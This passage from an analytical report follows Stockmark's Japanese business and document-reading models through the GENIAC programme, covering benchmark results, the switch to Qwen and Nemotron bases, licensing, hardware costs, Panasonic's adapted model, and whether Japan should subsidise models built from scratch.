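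The chart result is the strongest of the three. If both models answered the same 100 questions, chance would produce a gap of 11 between about 0.1% and 9% of the time, depending on how much their mistakes overlapped. The slide scores of 4.2 and 4.1 are practically a tie, though because of rounding they could be almost equal or almost 0.2 apart. GPT-4o graded the answers on both slides and documents, including its own. Models used as judges sometimes favour their own answers, and any such bias would have worked against Stockmark.

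The loss on JDocQA shouldn't count for much either, because a gap of 0.1 on the original version could come from flaws in the test. In *JAMMEval*, Sugiura, Maeda and colleagues (2026) checked the test by hand and removed 26% of its questions, often because the page was a title page or had too little on it to ask about. They also rewrote ambiguous questions and corrected wrong reference answers. Average accuracy across ten models then rose from 42.5% to 68.8%, and the ranking of the models changed somewhat.

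The lead over the other Japanese models is much larger, but those models have about a seventh as many parameters. A comparison with Qwen2.5-VL-72B would have been more useful, since Stockmark used that model's output as training data. Stockmark's results don't include it, so we can't tell from them whether Stockmark-2-VL-100B had overtaken it. Beating GPT-4o was not unusual by then. At the start of GENIAC's third round in July 2025, Ricoh said that its document model from the second round had also beaten GPT-4o (GENIAC, 2025).

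Small models have since become better at simple chart reading. According to *HakushoBench* (2026), models with 3 billion parameters already exceed 80% on JGraphQA. This Japanese chart test has questions modelled on the English test that Stockmark translated.

### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Stockmark-2-VL-100B still could not interpret some documents. In GDEP's case study, Arima attributed this to tacit knowledge, know-how that experienced workers use but have never recorded as data. For example, an engineer may understand from a drawing why a part is unusually thick, although the drawing gives only the measurement. Arima also said that engineers in manufacturing spend about 65% of their working time gathering information and 35% on research and development.

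Stockmark's third GENIAC project therefore aimed to build an industry-specific document model that could extract this knowledge, according to NEDO's list of projects selected in July 2025. Omi told the kickoff meeting that the industry was manufacturing, and that Stockmark would work on dense specialist documents and test the model with real manufacturing data. The plan is limited because a model can infer unwritten knowledge only if the documents contain some trace of it or similar cases appeared in training.

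Stockmark-DocReasoner, a 32-billion-parameter model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-32B-Instruct, appeared on 19 March 2026. Hosting company Featherless AI's *stockmark/Stockmark-DocReasoner-Qwen2.5-VL-32B* (2026) describes it as a model for engineering drawings, experimental reports and business documents. It can also convert a page into structured formats, or a drawing of a molecule into SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures. The description doesn't mention GENIAC, but the model probably came from the third project, because both have the same subject and ABEJA, another participant, reported the end of its own third-round project on 27 March.

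Featherless AI gives DocReasoner an overall score of 85.15 on JA-Business-Doc-RQ-Bench, a Japanese business document test, and 77.27% on BusinessSlideVQA, or 170 of the 220 questions. On JDocQA, DocReasoner's accuracy was 0.31, higher than both the Qwen model it started from and the newer Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking. This suggests that Stockmark's training helped, although the weaknesses of JDocQA also apply here. DocReasoner cannot be compared directly with Stockmark-2-VL-100B, because Stockmark reported average grades for the older model, while the new figures are percentages of correct answers. These tests also do not show whether DocReasoner can extract tacit knowledge. A benchmark for that would need experts to write down what they notice in a document that others miss.

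### What Stockmark gained and gave up

Stockmark stressed in its 2024 release announcement that it built the first model from scratch, and Arima still called this important in 2026. GDEP's case study gives no reason for the later switch to Qwen, and Stockmark doesn't seem to have published one.

Stockmark may have built DocReasoner on Qwen to reduce the computing it needed. By the same estimate as for the first model, pretraining Stockmark-2-100B took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or 88 days on the 384 chips that Stockmark used in 2024. Starting from Qwen avoids that pretraining and lets a small team devote its computing to documents. DocReasoner is also easier to run. At two bytes per parameter, it needs about 64 gigabytes and can just fit on one 80-gigabyte H100, while NVIDIA used four H100s to test Stockmark-2-100B. Size matters to customers who want to keep their documents on their own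 machines, and Arima said that demand for private installations was considerable.

Qwen was also a strong starting point for Japanese. In tests by Sugiura and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer and much smaller relative of DocReasoner's base, read Japanese documents better than OpenAI's GPT-5.1, though they ran GPT-5.1 with its reasoning turned off. With an 8-billion-parameter model performing this well, Stockmark would have needed a very good reason to keep paying for pretraining.

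In exchange, Stockmark gave up control over pretraining. It can't choose what went into Qwen, check whether a test question was in the training data, or remove a source it distrusts. It also depends on Alibaba to keep releasing good open models, although nobody can take back the weights it has already downloaded. The switch fits less well with METI's original case for GENIAC, because a Japanese company that adapts a Chinese model gains expertise in tuning and data but doesn't show that Japan could replace the base model. But the dependence began before the switch, because Stockmark had already used training examples from Qwen for both Stockmark-2 models.

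Stockmark changed its base model again within five months. In August 2026, *Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader* (Chen, Aida and colleagues, 2026) described a model built on NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni, which has about 31 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. Stockmark still used Qwen, generating the training data with Qwen3.6-27B.

### Turning pages into data

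JapanDocReader converts a page image into a structured file that records the type, position and content of each element, such as a heading or a table. To train it, Chen and colleagues generated pages automatically. A program chose each layout, Qwen filled it with Japanese text, and a browser drew the page. Because the program had placed every element, the labels were correct without anyone marking them by hand. Real factory documents may still contain stains, bad scans and odd layouts that the generated pages lack.

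Training on about 25,000 of these pages alone made the model much better at conversion but worse at answering questions about documents. Stockmark had seen the same forgetting when it updated Stockmark-13b with recent news, and the remedy was similar. Mixing in about 94,000 question-and-answer examples prevented much of the loss, and conversion stayed almost as good.

Chen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each page eight times and training favours the highest-scoring attempts. An invalid file scores zero, and a valid one is scored on how closely it matches the correct file. They kept only the pages whose scores varied enough, about 7,000, because the model learns nothing from eight equally good attempts. This improved conversion further but also caused some more forgetting.

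Conversion of this kind is also central to Stockmark's current GENIAC project. On 14 May 2026, METI and NEDO selected nine projects to make manufacturing and other data "AI-Ready", meaning prepared so AI can use it. METI's *Selection of Nine R&D Themes related to Making Manufacturing and Other Data* (2026) argues that public web data has driven much of AI's progress so far, and that companies' private data will matter more from now on. Each project lasts one year and must test its methods on real data and share its findings.

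Stockmark is working with 16 large companies, including Kobe Steel, Sumitomo Chemical, Teijin, Lion and the trading house Itochu, according to GDEP. The machinery and car parts maker JTEKT is also a partner and will convert drawings and manuals, according to Washinmura's *JTEKT Participates in GENIAC Project for AI-Ready Manufacturing Data* (2026), an automated news summary. Arima said that even these companies did not have much confidential data, and that Stockmark might add synthetic data when it tries to raise accuracy for practical use.

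Besides structuring documents, Stockmark plans to build an AI agent that interviews skilled workers and records their unwritten knowledge, according to NEDO's *「ポスト5G情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／製造業データ等のAI-Ready化に関する研究開発（GENIAC）」実施予定先一覧*. Such interviews can capture what documents miss, but people often find it hard to explain what they do by habit. Stockmark has begun trials with the companies but seems to have published no results by early December 2026. Outsiders will probably be unable to repeat the tests because the documents are confidential.

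## Who has used the models, and how were they received?

The best-documented user of Stockmark-100b is Panasonic, which trained the model further on information about its own products and tried the result in its offices and factories. The only other evidence of use is about 10,000 downloads, some compressed copies made by volunteers and a period of hosting by NVIDIA. Nobody outside Stockmark seems to have published a test of the hallucination claim or a comparison with the models of 2026.

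### What Stockmark released

Stockmark published the model on Hugging Face, where most developers share open-weight models. Anyone can download the pretrained model and the small file of matrices that turns it into the question-answering version. The 50 test questions are also there. Stockmark (2024) also linked to a demonstration page in its slides for the May 2024 meeting.

The download does not include the training text. Stockmark says on the download page that it will not release its business web pages, the part of the collection that was supposed to set the model apart. Most of the rest came from public sources such as Wikipedia and Common Crawl, so another developer could gather something similar. In the same GENIAC round, the National Institute of Informatics published its 172-billion-parameter model together with the pretraining data, according to NEDO, so outsiders can search that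 data for a benchmark's questions and answers. Only Stockmark can check whether its own model learned the answers to Stockmark Business Questions from ordinary news reports or from pages resembling the test.

Stockmark released Stockmark-100b and Stockmark-2-100B under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the models as long as they keep the copyright notice. Stockmark-2-VL-100B, a vision-language model that Stockmark trained from scratch, comes under Alibaba's Qwen licence because of its Qwen-generated training data. Under that licence, developers who train a model on Qwen's output must credit Qwen in their documentation, and companies with more than 100 million monthly users need Alibaba's permission for commercial use. Stockmark-DocReasoner, a vision-language model built on Qwen, has the looser Apache 2.0 licence, as does the Qwen model it is based on.

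### What it takes to run one

Each text model's parameters take up 192 gigabytes, more than two H100 chips can hold. Three could hold them, but NVIDIA tested Stockmark-2-100B on four. One likely reason is that software for running large models usually splits each layer evenly across the chips, and the model's eight shared sets of attention results divide evenly among four chips but not three. Four chips also leave 128 gigabytes free, enough in principle for about 11 inputs of the maximum length at once.

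Stockmark timed the first model on Inferentia2, Amazon's chip for running trained models. It took 1.86 seconds to write 100 Japanese characters, compared with 2.15 for GPT-3.5-turbo, 5.48 for GPT-4-turbo and 2.22 for Swallow-70b. Stockmark doesn't say how many chips it used. The comparison with OpenAI's models is rough, because their times depend on how busy OpenAI's servers were and probably include network delay. The lead over Swallow-70b is odd, because Stockmark-100b has over a third more parameters to process for each token. Stockmark may have given its own model more chips, or its tokens may cover more Japanese characters each. The model's 54 characters a second is much faster than most people read, so hardware cost was probably a bigger obstacle for users than speed.

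Users with less hardware can round the parameters to fewer bits, which saves memory but loses some accuracy. At four bits each, the parameters take up about 48 gigabytes, plus a few more for scaling factors, and fit on one H100. mlx-community's *Stockmark-2-100B-Instruct-beta-4bit*, from March 2025, is a volunteer four-bit conversion for Apple computers. Another volunteer, a4lg, offers compressed copies of the finished version in *GGUF version of Stockmark 2 100B Instruct* (2025) and suggests a roughly three-bit copy for a PC with 128 gigabytes of memory.

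a4lg warned that running the model on an ordinary processor is too slow for production use. The model uses every parameter for every token, so the processor must read the whole copy from memory each time. A PC that reads 90 gigabytes a second could manage at most about two tokens a second with a 48-gigabyte copy.

### Downloads, hosting and Stockmark's own products

The figure of about 10,000 downloads comes from NEDO's summary of the first project. The summary is undated but mentions an event in July 2024, so the count is from that month or later. By April 2025 the pretrained model was getting 746 downloads a month. Among the volunteer copies of Stockmark-2-100B, a4lg's had 46 downloads in a month and the Apple version had 25. Download counts are a poor measure of use because a company that reinstalls the model adds to the count each time, while one that keeps a copy on its own servers for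 years may count once.

NVIDIA began hosting Stockmark-2-100B as a trial service on 24 September 2025. It also offered a container, a package of software for running the model on a customer's own NVIDIA chips. NVIDIA's catalogue now lists the container as unsupported, and its latest version dates from 25 September 2025. Customers can still download the model from Hugging Face, but they have to maintain the software that runs it themselves.

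Stockmark also planned to use the models in its own products. Besides building the first one into Anews, it intended to sell access to it for other companies' software. NEDO lists Anews, SAT and custom systems for clients as uses for the document model. Ryuichi Tanimoto of Stockmark presented that model at a GENIAC event in January 2025 to about 160 people from user companies, software firms and investors. There was some demand for such a model. Taichi Adachi of Japan Airlines said at the event that the airline's internal question-answering system had trouble with charts and diagrams, according to GENIAC (2026), though he didn't mention Stockmark.

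It is less clear which products run on these models today. GDEP reports that Stockmark is installing more private systems through SAT, but doesn't identify the language models in them or in Aconnect. Arima said that before the language model answers, software from NVIDIA ranks the available material by how promising it looks, because too much text slows the model down and can make its answers less accurate. Whether customers see hallucinations therefore depends partly on this ranking, whichever model writes the answer.

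### Panasonic's own version

Panasonic Holdings was already using Anews when it started a joint project with Stockmark in March 2024. In an interview with GENIAC (2026), Kazuki Kozuka, who led development of the resulting Panasonic-LLM-100b, said that departments were raising about 100 problems a year that they hoped AI could solve. General models contained too little information about Panasonic's products, and the company worried about security. Building a separate model for each business, or one model entirely in-house, would have cost too much. Panasonic therefore looked for a partner and a single model that the whole group could adapt.

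Hiroshi Kutsumi, a senior executive at Panasonic, said the team had hypothesized that a smaller model trained only on accurate information would hallucinate less. Panasonic then chose Stockmark-100b, one of the largest models in Japan. Kutsumi praised its performance, and an unnamed Panasonic representative said Stockmark's selection for GENIAC was a decisive factor. Neither explained why Panasonic chose a large model after all.

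Judging by the dates, GENIAC is more likely than the model to have influenced Panasonic. In March 2024, METI had just selected Stockmark and the model was still two months from release, so at the outset Panasonic could judge Stockmark only by its earlier work and the government's choice. NEDO dates the collaboration to July 2024, perhaps because the companies announced it then or began work with the finished model. The subsidy seems to have helped Stockmark win a customer as well as pay for computing, although this account comes from GENIAC, which has an interest in telling it.

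Stockmark supplied the pretrained model and training advice. Panasonic then used continual pretraining to add its product and technical information, and tuned the model for different businesses. Continual pretraining can make a model forget what it learned earlier, a risk Stockmark had also faced when it added news to Stockmark-13b. Tatsu Hayashi, Stockmark's chief executive, said Stockmark had developed an efficient way to prevent this. The companies don't seem to have published the amount of text used, the cost of the training, or test results from before and after it.

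At the time of the interview, Panasonic was introducing the model on a trial basis across departments, factories and other sites. Kozuka demonstrated it with a question about an internet-connected service that the subsidiary Panasonic Electric Works sells for managing apartment buildings. Panasonic-LLM-100b correctly identified the service as Mobakan. GPT-4o answered AiSEG2, a different Panasonic product.

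Kozuka then said that hallucinations and refusals of this kind "do not occur" with Panasonic's model. One question chosen by the developer isn't enough to support that claim. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate on such questions is below 1%, the model would have to answer about 300 varied questions without a mistake. The comparison also favored Panasonic-LLM-100b, because GPT-4o had to answer from memory. A company that didn't want to train a model would give GPT-4o the product catalogue, and the test of Stockmark-13b showed how much a relevant page can help other models.

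The absence of refusals isn't necessarily a strength, since a model that never refuses will guess about products its training text barely covers. Stockmark had advertised that the original model would decline to answer rather than guess.

GENIAC's English page is dated 20 August 2026, but the interview is almost certainly older. GENIAC's report on the January 2025 event has the same date. Kutsumi also spoke of how much data the world "will" have by 2025, and Kozuka discussed plans to add images without mentioning the vision-language model Stockmark released in June 2025. The interview probably took place between mid-2024 and mid-2025.

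It is unknown whether Panasonic still uses the model. In January 2025 its group chief executive announced a global partnership with Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, according to slides by Tamao Okamoto of Panasonic (2025). Panasonic could be using both, since Kutsumi had said that general models suited broad uses while Panasonic-LLM-100b was better for the company's own operations.

### Missing from the leaderboards

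NEDO notes that the Nikkei, Japan's main business newspaper, covered the release of Stockmark-100b. The coverage shows that the model attracted attention, but the hallucination claim needed an independent test.

The Swallow Project, the research group behind the Swallow models, had evaluated more than 100 models on its current leaderboard by May 2026, including several from other GENIAC participants but none from Stockmark. This absence is not evidence of low quality, because PLaMo-100B is missing too. Cost may be part of the reason. The largest open model on the list that uses all its parameters for every token has 72 billion. The bigger ones use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, which makes them cheaper to run.

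GENIAC had its own common evaluation. NEDO's *100B/1Tパラメータからなる大規模マルチモーダル基盤モデルの構築* describes tests of the main models with leaderboards from the company Weights & Biases, and reports that PLaMo-100B beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Jaster, a collection of Japanese language tests. NEDO's summary of Stockmark's project gives no score from the common evaluation and doesn't mention JGLUE, although that test was part of METI's definition of success.

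*Nejumi LLM Leaderboard3* from Weights & Biases, the best-known Japanese leaderboard, has a category for truthfulness, but the company had not yet implemented a test for it. A model could do well there on comprehension, translation and general knowledge, but its ranking might not have shown how often it made things up.

### How PLaMo-100B aged

Preferred Elements published more that outsiders could check. In their paper on PLaMo-100B, Abe and colleagues reported that the model scored higher than a version of GPT-4 on Jaster and on Rakuda, another Japanese benchmark. They also said they had left Jaster's practice examples out of the training data, as GENIAC's rules required. These are the developer's own results, but others can run the same tests.

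About a year later, the same group of companies built PLaMo 2, an 8-billion-parameter model, in GENIAC's second round. NEDO's project summary compares the model with the 100-billion-parameter generation.

| Test | PLaMo 2, 8 billion | PLaMo, 100 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JMMLU (exam questions) | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Jaster, no worked examples | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Jaster, four worked examples | 0.63 | 0.61 |
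| Japanese MT-bench (out of 10) | 7.0 | 6.4 |

Every row compares tuned versions except JMMLU, which compares pretrained models. The small model tied on one row and did better on the others, with about a twelfth of the parameters. Its developers used language models to produce better training text. They also removed parts of a 31-billion-parameter model to cut it to 8 billion, then trained the smaller model to imitate a larger one.

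Stockmark-100b has probably fallen at least as far behind newer models on general tests as PLaMo-100B has, since it was trained on less than half as much text. The PLaMo comparison doesn't test business knowledge, so Stockmark-100b's may have held up better, although it stops in early 2024.

### Should Japan pay for models built from scratch?

Critics of the subsidy can point out that a small model quickly caught up with PLaMo-100B, and that training a foreign model further on Japanese text is a cheaper alternative. In August 2025, the Swallow team's version of Meta's Llama 3.3, adapted this way, scored 0.658 on a test of Japanese knowledge, according to the project's website, Swallow LLM. OpenAI's larger open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.635. The lead is small, but the Swallow team didn't have to pay to pretrain a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch.

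Foreign models also led the overall results. GPT-5 averaged 0.891 on five Japanese tasks, and the best open-weight model, from Alibaba's Qwen family, averaged 0.823. Most of those tasks test reasoning, mathematics, science or coding, and the Swallow team found that the top models did about equally well in Japanese and English on matching tests. A Japanese developer seeking general ability is therefore unlikely to gain much from training a model from scratch.

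Local knowledge is a better reason to specialise. FinWave Japan's *Preferred Networks、金融特化の小規模言語モデルPLaMo 3.0 Finを公開* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter finance model released in November 2026. Further training on mainly Japanese financial text raised the model's average on a finance benchmark from 48.0 to 55.8. It still trailed Alibaba's similar-sized Qwen3.5-9B, which averaged 60.1, but beat it by 14 points on questions about Japanese securities rules and practice. The result fits Stockmark's original argument about training text but doesn't show that the model has to be large.

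Some observers doubted from the beginning that models needed to be so large. *業務特化型に活路を見出す日本の生成AI* (2024), an article from Asahi Kasei's research arm, argued that general models were more powerful and expensive than many business tasks required, and pointed to compact models from NTT and NEC. If a model is so large that running it at full precision takes several data-centre chips, few people outside big companies will use it, and its developer will get little feedback.

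Defenders put more weight on skills than on any one model. GENIAC reports that Kinoshita of ABEJA said at one of its events that Japan's pool of people able to develop and apply language models was growing, and warned that domestic companies would fall behind if the field lost momentum. ABEJA is not a neutral party, since it also receives the subsidy, but the PLaMo papers give the argument some support. Abe and colleagues wrote that the PLaMo-100B project had made them more confident of producing training data themselves, and better data was central to PLaMo 2. Although PLaMo 2 made PLaMo-100B look wasteful, it may have benefited from the experience of building the earlier model.

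Panasonic doesn't seem to have published a comparison between its Stockmark model and a foreign open-weight model trained on the same product information. Asking both models the same questions would have tested more directly whether Stockmark's pretraining made any difference to a customer. If they had performed equally well, the remaining reasons to build from scratch would be engineering skills and independence from foreign suppliers, which matter more to METI than to a factory manager who needs the right answer.
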